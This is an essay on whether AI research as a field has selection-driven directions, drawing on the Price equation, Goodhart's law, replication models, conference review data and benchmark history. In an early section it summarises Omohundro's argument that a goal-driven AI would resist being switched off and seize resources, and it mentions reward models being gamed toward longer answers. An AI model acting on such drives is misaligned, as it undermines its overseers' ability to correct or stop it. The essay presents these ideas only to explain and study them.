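# The AI research field as a selection process: whether it has directions of its own

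## What it means to say that a research field has drives

Several kinds of organisation contribute to research in artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, known in the field as frontier laboratories, train the most capable models of their time. University groups publish papers and train students. Funders, from government agencies to private investors, pay for staff and computing power. Conferences choose which papers to publish. Benchmarks, which are shared tests with a score, let researchers compare models or methods, and leaderboards rank the results in public. The models are also part of the field, because engineers copy them, adapt them and train new ones on their outputs.

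Some researchers argue that competition among methods, laboratories and models works like natural selection. On this view, those that do well under the prevailing rules multiply, others dwindle, and the field moves in a direction that nobody in it chose. A stronger version of the claim adds that the direction would be the same if people with other aims held the same posts. A drive, in this sense, is a direction of change in a whole field that would persist even if its people were replaced in this way. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has called processes of this kind "agent-agnostic".

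### Drives in machines and drives in a field

The word "drives" has an earlier use in AI that is easy to confuse with this one. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) applied it to tendencies of advanced AI systems "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in a conference volume in 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, explains the argument using the example of a chess-playing robot.

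Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning games of chess and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. If it can rewrite its own software, it has reason to improve its algorithm, because a better one will help in every later game. It also has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to protect it, because a rewrite that accidentally changed the goal would spoil every later game by the standard of its present goal. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess without power. More energy and hardware would let it play more chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them. Omohundro argues that almost any goal would lead to the same behaviour.

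Each step requires a goal and a system that can foresee how its actions will affect that goal. The members of a research field have goals, many of them in conflict, but the field itself has no goal and cannot plan. Omohundro notes that markets and evolution push agents towards more rational behaviour only by punishing weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting at the time, whereas a self-improving machine could look for all its weaknesses in advance. A field is subject only to the outside pressure that markets and evolution exert. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, separates the same two lines of argument about AI systems. One derives power-seeking from the usefulness of power for nearly any goal, and the other derives it from natural selection.

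So the only part of Omohundro's definition that applies to a field is a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it. In a field, this would be a persistent direction with no mind or wish behind it, so the argument for it has to be based on something other than goals.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual candidate is selection. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. As long as all three hold, the population will change.

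Lewontin's conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and he wrote that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genetic inheritance. They do not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the total still rises. Differences in growth rate are therefore enough for selection in AI research, even if the field has too much money for there to be a struggle for existence.

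Applied to AI research, the conditions pick out different things in different channels:

| Channel | What varies | How it passes on | What makes some variants spread faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Research methods and habits | Students learn from supervisors; groups imitate successful groups | Accepted papers, academic posts |
| Benchmarks | Model designs and training techniques | Researchers reuse the code and recipes of high scorers | Scores on the shared test |
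| Money and computing power | Research directions | Projects leave behind trained staff, tools and results for the next project | Grants, investment, access to chips |
| Races between laboratories | Company policies, such as time spent on safety tests | Staff move or found new companies; rivals copy | Customers, capital, being first |
| Copying of AI systems | The behaviour of models | New models start from older ones or learn from their outputs | Adoption by users and developers |

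The last column lists selection rules. A selection rule is whatever decides which papers, methods, laboratories or models continue and multiply.

The fit is much better in some rows than in others. Supervisors and students come close to parents and offspring, and Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, applied the three conditions to research methods directly. Frontier laboratories are few, and they seldom die or leave anything that resembles offspring. Boudry and Friederich stress that Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, which a process can meet to a greater or lesser degree. In their account a process becomes less Darwinian as traits pass sideways between lineages and as designers with foresight make large deliberate jumps. AI research has plenty of both. A useful training technique can move from one laboratory to all its rivals without anybody founding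 or closing anything. (Their own target is the argument, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also make, that natural selection among AIs may lead to selfish traits.)

Selection can also act at several levels at once, sometimes in opposing directions. In one of Lewontin's examples, a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, a defective particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell, but moulds that carry only defective particles die. Similarly, a habit of cutting corners might spread from team to team inside a company and eventually drive away its customers. Anyone who says a habit has an advantage therefore has to say at which level.

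The conditions are so weak that a field meeting them is unsurprising. Lewontin himself complained in 1970 that biologists had more than enough theory about selection above and below the level of the organism but almost no direct evidence for it. A population can meet all three conditions and still change mostly for reasons other than selection. To find out how much selection contributes, we need a way to divide the change into parts.

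### The Price equation

The evolutionary theorist George Price published such a division in 1970. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) explains it with apples. A shop has three apples, with quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes only the best one, so average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket. Now suppose the shopper handled all three first, and the bruising lowered each apple's quality by 0.05. The apple in the basket then has quality 0.85, so average quality has risen by 0.35. Choosing contributed +0.4 and bruising −0.05.

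Apples in a basket have not reproduced. The "descendant" of each apple is simply the same apple later on, which is why the method also works for papers, companies and other things that have no young. In general form the equation reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Each research group has a value z for the trait of interest. The average of z over all groups is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. A group's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness over all groups. Cov(w,z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which equals the average of wz minus w̄z̄. It is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. Δz, without a bar, is the average trait value of a group's successors minus the group's own value. E(wΔz) is the average over all groups of this difference multiplied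 by the group's number of successors. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the part containing Cov(w,z) the selection term and the part containing E(wΔz) the transmission term.

A made-up field illustrates the equation. Half of its research groups are careful (z = 1) and half are fast (z = 0), so z̄ is the share of careful groups. A careful group leaves 1 successor. A fast group leaves 1.5 because it publishes more and places more of its students. Average fitness is therefore 1.25. The covariance is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.5 − (1.25 × 0.5) = −0.125. Dividing this by average fitness gives a selection term of −0.1. If all successors keep their parent group's habits, the transmission term is zero, and the careful share falls from 50% to 40% in one round, then to 31%, 23%, 16% and about 12% over the next four.

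The average fell because the membership of the field changed, not because any group lowered its standards. The decline also slows down, and Gardner's version of the selection term shows why. In that version, the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. The slope here is always −0.5, but the variance drops from 0.25 at the start to about 0.10 when only 12% of groups are careful. The careful groups' share then falls by less than four percentage points in the next round, compared with ten in the first. Once the last careful group has gone, the field is as fast as it can be, but the selection term is zero and there is no longer any selection on carefulness.

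Now suppose that people can change their habits, and that one in six of the successors of fast groups decides to become careful. Selection alone would reduce the careful share to 40%. A sixth of the remaining 60% then switch, which adds ten points, so the transmission term is +0.1 and the share stays at 50%. This balance is stable, so if the careful share had already fallen to 12%, the same rate of switching would raise it back towards half. If one in three switched, the careful share would rise to 60% in the first round, even though careful groups would still leave fewer successors.

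Reactions can also add to the decline. If no one switches to careful work, and one in ten successors of careful groups sees what hiring committees want and switches to fast work, the share of careful groups falls to 36% rather than 40%.

Intent enters the equation through the transmission term, so a dispute about drives becomes a fairly definite dispute about which term is larger and whether intentions are themselves subject to selection. Suppose students pick up the inclination to switch to careful work from their supervisors, and people who act on it end up with fewer successors. The inclination then becomes rarer, and the +0.1 shrinks each round. The strong claim about drives is that good intentions do not last, so it depends on something like this. But the inclination may instead come from outside the process, through general education, the law or public opinion. Those sources would renew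 it every round, so selection among groups could not eliminate it.

A steady trend alone is not enough to tell whether selection or transmission is producing it. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each learner took songs from five singers of the previous generation. In one run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but tended to forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot more detail than selection added. The songs became simpler in all three runs, along nearly identical curves. Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. Nettle argues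 that nobody can do so for culture, because people copy one another for purposes of their own and alter what they copy in consistent directions.

The equation is an identity. It holds for any population and, as Gardner points out, makes no prediction about what will happen next. It also does not settle what causes what. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the split from elementary algebra and calls such decompositions pure descriptions of change, which acquire a causal meaning only with further assumptions. Okasha and Otsuka similarly argue, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, that the terms stand for causes only if one adds a causal model and can defend it. In the example, a selection term of −0.1 records that fast groups left more successors. Haste may have produced the extra successors, or the fast groups may have happened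 to be at richer universities. The equation proves nothing about AI, but it identifies quantities for researchers to measure.

### Correlated traits and Goodhart's law

The hiring committees in the example counted papers. Careful work takes longer, so they selected against it even though they had no objection to it. Carefulness was a correlated trait, meaning one that changes under selection because it is tied to the trait being rewarded. Any trait that covaries with fitness will change in this way, whatever the reason for the covariance.

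*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would find an answer. In the example, informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality. Selection for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better, even though nobody asked for longer answers.

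A count of papers and a reward model's rating are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for something that people care about but cannot measure directly. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or processes select on it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when somebody uses them for control. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) treats the proxy in a competitive system, such as publication counts in science or profit in markets, as the cultural equivalent of fitness. In the Price equation, w then depends on the proxy.

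Several different mechanisms go under the one name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and is unavoidable. A score consists of the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for luck. If true ability and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a normal distribution, a model that scores ten points above the mean is on average only five points above it in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team chosen by height alone and suggests Bayesian statistics as the remedy, which here means discounting the score for its known noise.

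Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. The proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range, but selection pushes towards extreme values, where the relation is different. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their limit. In causal Goodhart, the person in charge acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything more. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led some people to breed cobras.

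The result of optimising an imperfect measure depends on how large its rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. When the tail is long, further optimisation can be counterproductive. A research field may therefore be safer selecting on a benchmark that is slightly wrong nearly everywhere than on one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

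Regressional and extremal effects need only a selection rule, so they would appear even in a field where no researcher knew of the score. Adversarial effects also require people who know the score and act on that knowledge. People who discuss research culture often fail to distinguish these two situations.

### Selection, incentives and lock-in

Suppose hiring committees start to count papers. Some group leaders notice and begin to publish one study as three. They are responding to an incentive, meaning they know the rule and change their behavior because of it. Such a change can spread within a year and reverse just as quickly when the committees stop counting.

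Selection can work even if no leader knows how committees decide and all of them carry on as before. The groups that happen to publish more will place more students, and those students will work as their supervisors did. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the giraffe's neck, which grew longer over the generations without any animal stretching it. The process takes about as long as a career, and appeals to researchers' consciences will have little effect on it because nobody is acting against their conscience. In the Price equation, the incentive works through the transmission term and selection through the covariance term. Both may lower the share of careful groups by the same amount, so distinguishing them requires more than a graph of that share. It requires records of individual groups over time, which show whether the groups changed or were replaced by others.

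Lock-in occurs when an early advantage, possibly an accidental one, has grown so large that alternatives are hard to pursue. The growth of that advantage is called path dependence. Imagine two methods of equal merit. Students prefer to go where the software and the teachers already are, so the number of successors each group leaves is proportional to its method's current share. A method that starts with 55% of the groups has 60% after one round, 69% after two and 96% after four. If it had started with 45%, it would have almost disappeared by then. Fitness covaries with method in this example, so selection is taking place in the formal sense, but the result depends on which method started ahead. In the field of careful and fast groups, by contrast, the fast groups take over from every mixed starting point if no group switches methods.

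Selection can also end in lock-in, where the effect of a rule persists after the rule is gone. If a committee begins to reward careful work only after the last careful group has closed, it will find no one to appoint, and students will have no one to learn from.

Braganza uses "lock-in" slightly differently, to mean the persistence of a system whose faults are common knowledge, such as the reliance on journal impact factors. This sense matters because Braganza's model combines knowing responses and selection in one simulation. Its agents choose how much effort to make, partly to outrank their competitors on a proxy and partly out of a real commitment to a shared goal. Agents who score below a threshold on the proxy may be removed, and newcomers copy the practices of the winners. Selection alone would drive the agents to practices that serve only the proxy. Their shared commitment restrains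 this shift, while competition still limits how far they can pursue the goal. The simulation doesn't establish how strong such commitments are in actual laboratories. But because the two mechanisms together produce a different outcome from either alone, even a good measurement of a field's incentives would not determine its direction.

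## How publication and hiring select research methods

Unlike Braganza's agents, the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 simulation don't respond to the rules by which they are selected. They never cheat, and each keeps the same methods for as long as it exists. If research quality falls in such a population, selection alone is enough to lower it.

### Laboratories with power and effort

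The model contains 100 laboratories. Each has a power, W, which is its probability of getting a positive result when the hypothesis it tests is true. Power here covers the whole investigation and not just the final statistical test. High power is easy to achieve, because a laboratory that supports every hypothesis will never miss a true one. The hard part is to keep false positives down at the same time, and that takes effort, e, on a scale from 1 to 100. The false-positive rate α is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

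α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Effort costs time. In each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, which equals 1 at the lowest effort and about 0.63 at an effort of 75, where all the laboratories begin. One new hypothesis in ten is true. With power at 0.8, the formulas give these results for 1,000 time steps:

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | False share of findings |
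|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 20% | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 80 | 600 | 88% |

In the model, the least careful laboratory has almost nine times as many findings to publish as the most careful one. It runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so most of the difference comes from false positives. It also makes more true discoveries, because the model keeps statistical power constant as effort falls, but readers cannot tell its 80 true findings from its 600 false ones.

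In the model, a laboratory earns one point for a positive result on a new hypothesis and half a point for a replication. Journals accept every replication, whatever its outcome, but never accept negative results on new hypotheses.

At the end of each time step, one laboratory closes and another founds a successor. The program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It also draws ten at random and makes the one with the most points the parent. The successor inherits its parent's power, effort and tendency to replicate. In runs where a trait can evolve, it has a 1% chance of a small random change, equally likely to raise or lower it. The transmission term in the Price equation is therefore close to zero, and the selection term accounts for nearly all of the change.

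Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of their model 50 times for a million time steps. When they fixed effort and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so laboratories found support for every hypothesis they tested. They consider this case unrealistic because no research group could get away with such methods. But institutions could keep power fairly high, since some aspects of it are measurable, whereas reviewers find false positives hard to assess. Smaldino and McElreath therefore ran another version in which they fixed power and let effort evolve. As effort collapsed, the share of false findings rose. Even the laboratories that make the least effort honestly report what their methods find, and their students learn those methods in good faith.

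### What replication does and doesn't prevent

Smaldino and McElreath tested whether heavy penalties for failed replications would keep simulated laboratories from becoming careless. A laboratory lost 100 points if another group failed to replicate its finding, which is more than most would earn from new findings in a typical life of 100 time steps. When a quarter or half of all studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

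To find out why, they built a simpler version in which no laboratory produces new ones, and half of the laboratories have an effort of 75 and the other half 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored higher on average, but the highest scores belonged to careless laboratories that happened to avoid a failed replication.

When only the top-scoring laboratory in a random draw of ten produces a successor, a method's average score matters little. Suppose half of all laboratories are careless and replication ruins four out of five of them. One laboratory in ten is then careless but unpunished, and a draw of ten will include at least one of these about two-thirds of the time. If such a laboratory always has the top score, careless laboratories will produce about two-thirds of the successors, even though most careless laboratories have been ruined. If replication ruined nine out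 of ten, they would produce only about 40%, and the share of careful laboratories would grow. Much therefore depends on how often a field catches its errors and how steeply it rewards those at the top.

In a further experiment, the tendency to replicate could itself evolve, starting from 1% of studies. The 2016 paper reported a slow rise to about 8%, but this was the result of a programming error. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found that the original program did not use each laboratory's own replication rate. In the corrected version, replication climbed to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 time steps and then declined. Effort still collapsed, and the false-positive rate reached 67%. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed the error in a correction to their paper and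 noted that their conclusions were unaffected.

The payoffs explain the surge. Leaving penalties aside, a new study at an effort of 75 has a 12.5% chance of a positive result, so it earns 0.125 points on average, while a replication always earns 0.5. Replication therefore earns more points until effort drops below about 4, where more than half of new studies come out positive. Journals accept a replication whatever it finds, so effort spent on it only takes up time. Kohrt and colleagues conclude that effort fell during this phase because selection favoured careless replications. Such replications do little to correct the literature. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) found with an earlier model that whatever makes first findings unreliable makes replications unreliable too.

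### Statistical power over six decades

For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, dating from 1960 to 2011. Power here means the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had complained in 1962 that most studies in his field had too little of it. Across the reviews, average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so studies missed such effects about three times out of four. The year explained about 0.1% of the variation in average power between reviews, so power had not visibly improved despite five decades of complaints.

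Competition for posts became harder in at least one place. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count in which new evolutionary biology hires at the CNRS, the French national research agency, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

The reviews support the model less strongly than they would if power had fallen over time. In the simulation, quality starts high and sinks, but in the reviews, power was already low in 1960 and stayed low. Selection may have lowered it before then, but it is also possible that most researchers had the resources for only small studies. The reviews also don't separate selection from strategy. Higginson and Munafò built a model of researchers who aim to maximise their career success, and according to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, those researchers do best with small studies that have only 10–40% power. Smaldino and McElreath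 think the truth is probably a mixture of selection and strategy, and say the available evidence is insufficient to decide.

### From hypotheses to scores

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, looks different from psychology. Its researchers seldom test whether a hypothesis is true. More often they propose a method and compare its score on a shared test with the scores of older methods. But Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold wherever negative results are harder to publish or lower effort increases output, and there is reason to think that machine learning meets both conditions.

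Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that negative results go underreported and that reviewers often treat scale and complexity as signs of depth. He adds that when a paper changes several things at once, it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. He does not count how often any of this happens.

A new method can appear better than an old one when it isn't, because training involves random choices and scores vary from one run to the next. Suppose a researcher tries five versions of a new method, all exactly as good as the old one, runs each once, and compares the best with a single run of the old method. All six scores come from the same distribution, so the old method will score highest only one time in six. The other five times, the researcher will have an apparent improvement to publish without having done anything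 dishonest. Running every version many times would show that the methods are equally good, but would take many times as much computing power. Weak baselines have a similar effect. If the researcher spends weeks adjusting the new method but runs the old one with its default settings, some of the gain will come from the adjusting.

There is also an opposing bias toward established methods. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods benefit from years of tuning, and that a new approach must redo much of this work before it can compete. This can make a small variation on a familiar method look better than it is and a radical departure look worse.

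Open code and data should make errors easier to catch. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers replicate less than 1% of work in psychology, where replication requires recruiting new participants. In machine learning, replication may take only a download and some computer time. But running the same program with the same random choices will reproduce a score even if it was due to luck. Testing whether the method is better requires varying the conditions, which few groups can afford to do for the largest models. Open code also lets other groups adopt a method without waiting for a student to bring it. Smaldino and McElreath expect any copying of successful groups to speed up the selection of methods.

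Researchers who check others' work now have a prominent place to publish their results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, became an official track of the NeurIPS conference in 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). Kohrt and colleagues' corrected simulation suggests that such a track will help only if its reviewers are strict about the quality of the replications.

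The model describes hiring least well. Many people with doctorates in machine learning join companies, where a working product may matter more than a long list of papers. To the extent that it does, publication has less influence over whose research habits spread.

### Volume and disagreement at the conferences

In machine learning, conferences play the role that journals play in most sciences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 1,678 submissions in 2014 (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Submissions rose to 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and the conference accepted 24.5% of those it received in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR, another leading conference, had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, 2026).

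The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much acceptance depends on chance. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first accepted, though the experiment was small and the figure uncertain. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the share was 50.6% when they repeated the experiment in 2021. A committee choosing at random would have rejected about 78%. The committees therefore agreed much more often than they would have by chance, but they were far from consistent. They were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, although submissions had multiplied.

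NeurIPS has grown a lot since then. The conference's chairs write that in 2025 they had to recruit many first-time area chairs, the people who oversee reviewers, and that there were too few experts on new topics. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with authors, then staying silent or critical in private. The chairs believe decisions still met the standard of earlier years. They did not repeat the two-committee experiment, so there is no comparable figure for 2025.

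Noise in peer review weakens selection for quality and can turn it into selection for quantity. Suppose a careful group submits two papers a year and a hurried group submits five. Discerning reviewers might accept 60% of the careful papers and 15% of the hurried ones, which gives the careful group 1.2 accepted papers a year and the hurried group 0.75. If reviewing is noisier, the rates might move to 40% and 20%, which gives the careful group 0.8 and the hurried group 1.0. Reviewers prefer careful work in both cases, but in the second case a hiring committee that counts papers will hire from the hurried group.

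### Papers and reviews written by AI

Language models have made papers and reviews easier to write. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked for help on social media because he suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, then examined all the conference's papers and reviews. It classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 9% of the submissions as more than half AI-generated. As a control, it ran the software on reviews from 2022 and found no fully human text misclassified as fully AI-generated.

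The same detector flagged far more text as AI-generated at NeurIPS in 2026 than in 2025. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) compared about 1,000 submissions to the conference's datasets track from each year. The share with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. In the track for position papers, which argue for a view, the detector flagged every passage in 28.2% of submissions, up from 8.2%. That track's rules required people to write the papers themselves, and the chairs rejected 18.4% of submissions without review. These shares depend heavily on the detector's settings. When the chairs had it judge passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the share of position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. The growth from year to year is more reliable, because the chairs used the same settings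 for both years.

The chairs complained mainly that authors who submit AI-written text leave reviewers to verify it. In Smaldino and McElreath's terms, AI changes how much output a laboratory gives up by putting in more effort. If a careful paper takes four months of experiments and checks, a hurried one takes one month, and both take two months to write, the hurried group produces papers twice as fast. If AI cuts the writing to half a month, the hurried group produces them three times as fast, because writing was a larger part of its work. If AI also cuts the experiments and checks to a quarter of the time, the ratio returns to two. AI tools therefore help careless groups most when they speed up writing more than checking.

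There is little evidence so far that AI assistance to reviewers changes which papers are accepted. In 2026, ICML, a third large conference, randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík 2026) reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, although reviews were 5.5–7% longer where the rules allowed AI. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted in a later survey that they had used a model. The two groups' use of AI therefore differed less than the rules did, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of the rules than about the effects of AI assistance.

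### AI tools and the range of research

AI tools may also affect which questions and methods survive. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for others.

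This comes close to measuring the covariance between a research method and success. It is still a correlation, though the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They also found that AI users were more likely to become project leaders at all, but the evidence for this is weak, with a p-value below 0.2 in only four of the six disciplines.

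Hao and colleagues measured breadth by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then comparing the diameters of equally large samples. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for samples of AI papers than for the others. Papers that built on the same AI study also engaged 22% less with one another. The popularity of a topic and its priority for funders explained almost none of the concentration, while the availability of data explained much of it. Narrowness would then be a correlated trait, which spreads because AI is most useful where data are plentiful.

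The effect on science as a whole must be smaller than 4.63%, since AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Hao and colleagues also left out computer science and mathematics, and most of their data predate large language models, so their result may not hold for AI research itself.

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used a simulation to study methods instead of topics. They use "epistemic monoculture" to mean a community whose members all do research in the same way. Each of their 100 simulated researchers has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. In each round, a researcher may copy a successful neighbour, try changing one decision within their own expertise, or consult an AI tool that advises on ten of the 20 decisions. The tool advises everyone to copy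 the choices of whoever is doing best at the time.

On average, this uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25%. It improved the final results only if the ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and researchers did not consult the tool too often. When the two sets of decisions were closely connected, the advice barely improved results, and heavy use made them worse. Communities with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up worse off than they would have been without the tool, because everyone settled on a fairly good strategy before anyone found a better one.

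Picking at random from the top tenth of strategies helped only when the halves were nearly separate. Advice suited to each researcher's other decisions helped much more widely and, when used lightly, maintained or slightly increased diversity. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that this tool is highly idealised because it always identifies the single change that would help most.

### Researchers who care about the truth

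One objection to Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which only publications matter, is that real scientists care about truth and their reputations. This objection applies less directly to Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, where researchers aren't trying to accumulate publications and adopt a change only if it improves their strategy. Even so, they can converge too early.

Smaldino and McElreath agree that most scientists are honest, and their model already assumes this. But honest researchers may not know which methods produce false findings. The model also includes reputation, since a laboratory loses 100 points when its finding fails to replicate. Smaldino and McElreath doubt that careful scientists can keep their methods going by cooperating. Careful work gives knowledge to everyone who relies on it, but laboratories need posts and students to pass on their methods. They therefore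 favour changing what institutions reward. Others have proposed ways to do this, such as funding lotteries.

This reply is incomplete because the laboratories in the model cannot learn. A laboratory that began to doubt its findings could not slow down, and its students could become more careful only through random change, whereas real researchers can make both changes deliberately. In the earlier example of careful and fast groups, a modest rate of switching to careful work was enough to offset selection. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation includes no such switching, so it cannot show how much would be needed.

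Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that careers rarely depend on publication counts alone. In some fields, they write, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues may matter enough to keep standards high. In machine learning, engineers who try a published method soon learn whether it works for them, but their experience can offset the effect of counting papers only if it influences who gets hired and whose students find jobs.

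## How benchmarks select research ideas and models

Machine learning papers usually support their claims with a score on a benchmark, a test already used to evaluate other methods. Company executives quote the same kinds of scores to shareholders, so benchmarks can influence the field even where researchers aren't judged by their publications. Benchmarks became this important because the people who funded AI research deliberately changed their policy.

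### From peer judgement to automatic scores

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the change through interviews, archives and computational analysis. From 1955 to 1987, AI researchers had many rival theories of how to make a machine think and no agreed way to compare them. Governments gave them large grants with little oversight. Researchers judged the field's progress as most scientists do, through peer review and a slowly formed consensus, which Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. But the rival camps never converged, their projects fell short of the early promises, and funders cut their support in the late 1980s.

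The United States government then stopped paying researchers to settle what intelligence is and asked instead for measurable progress on tasks of military or commercial interest. Lotfi and colleagues call DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, the most important of these government funders. They describe the resulting method, the Common Task Framework, as combining shared datasets, hidden test data and automatic scoring.

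In such a contest, the organisers might collect recordings of speech with correct transcripts and divide them into two parts. Competitors receive the recordings and transcripts in the first part and may use them however they like. The organisers hold back the second part for testing, so a program cannot do well by memorising transcripts. A computer compares each program's output with the correct transcripts and counts the errors. An official can read the result without understanding the theory behind any of the programs.

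Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation. Under organic evaluation, researchers can value a theory for its simplicity or for how much it explains, as well as for its accuracy. The new tests measured only accuracy. That suited methods from probability and statistics, which entered the field in large numbers. From 2012, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, displaced most other approaches. Koch and Peterson attribute its success less to an intellectual advance than to large datasets and faster computers, which helped it more than they helped its rivals. They call the resulting focus on building ever-larger deep learning models an epistemic monoculture.

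Larger models are harder to interpret and use more electricity. Nobody set out to reward either feature. Both are correlated traits, meaning that they spread because they come with larger size, which raises accuracy.

Identifiable people therefore wrote the selection rule in this channel, and they wanted to know what their money was buying. Whether the field could now easily stop following that rule is a separate question.

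### How the loop works

A cycle begins when someone publishes a test on which existing methods do badly. Research groups compete on it, the winners publish their methods, and others copy and modify them. Scores rise until the test is saturated, meaning that the best methods all score too high for it to distinguish between them. Then someone publishes a harder test. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language model benchmarks in which saturation had become the norm.

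The most famous benchmark contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won it in 2012, and researchers and funding then moved to neural networks.

Researchers in this field copy each other's work very quickly. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and public challenges with leaderboards. A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and compare the scores.

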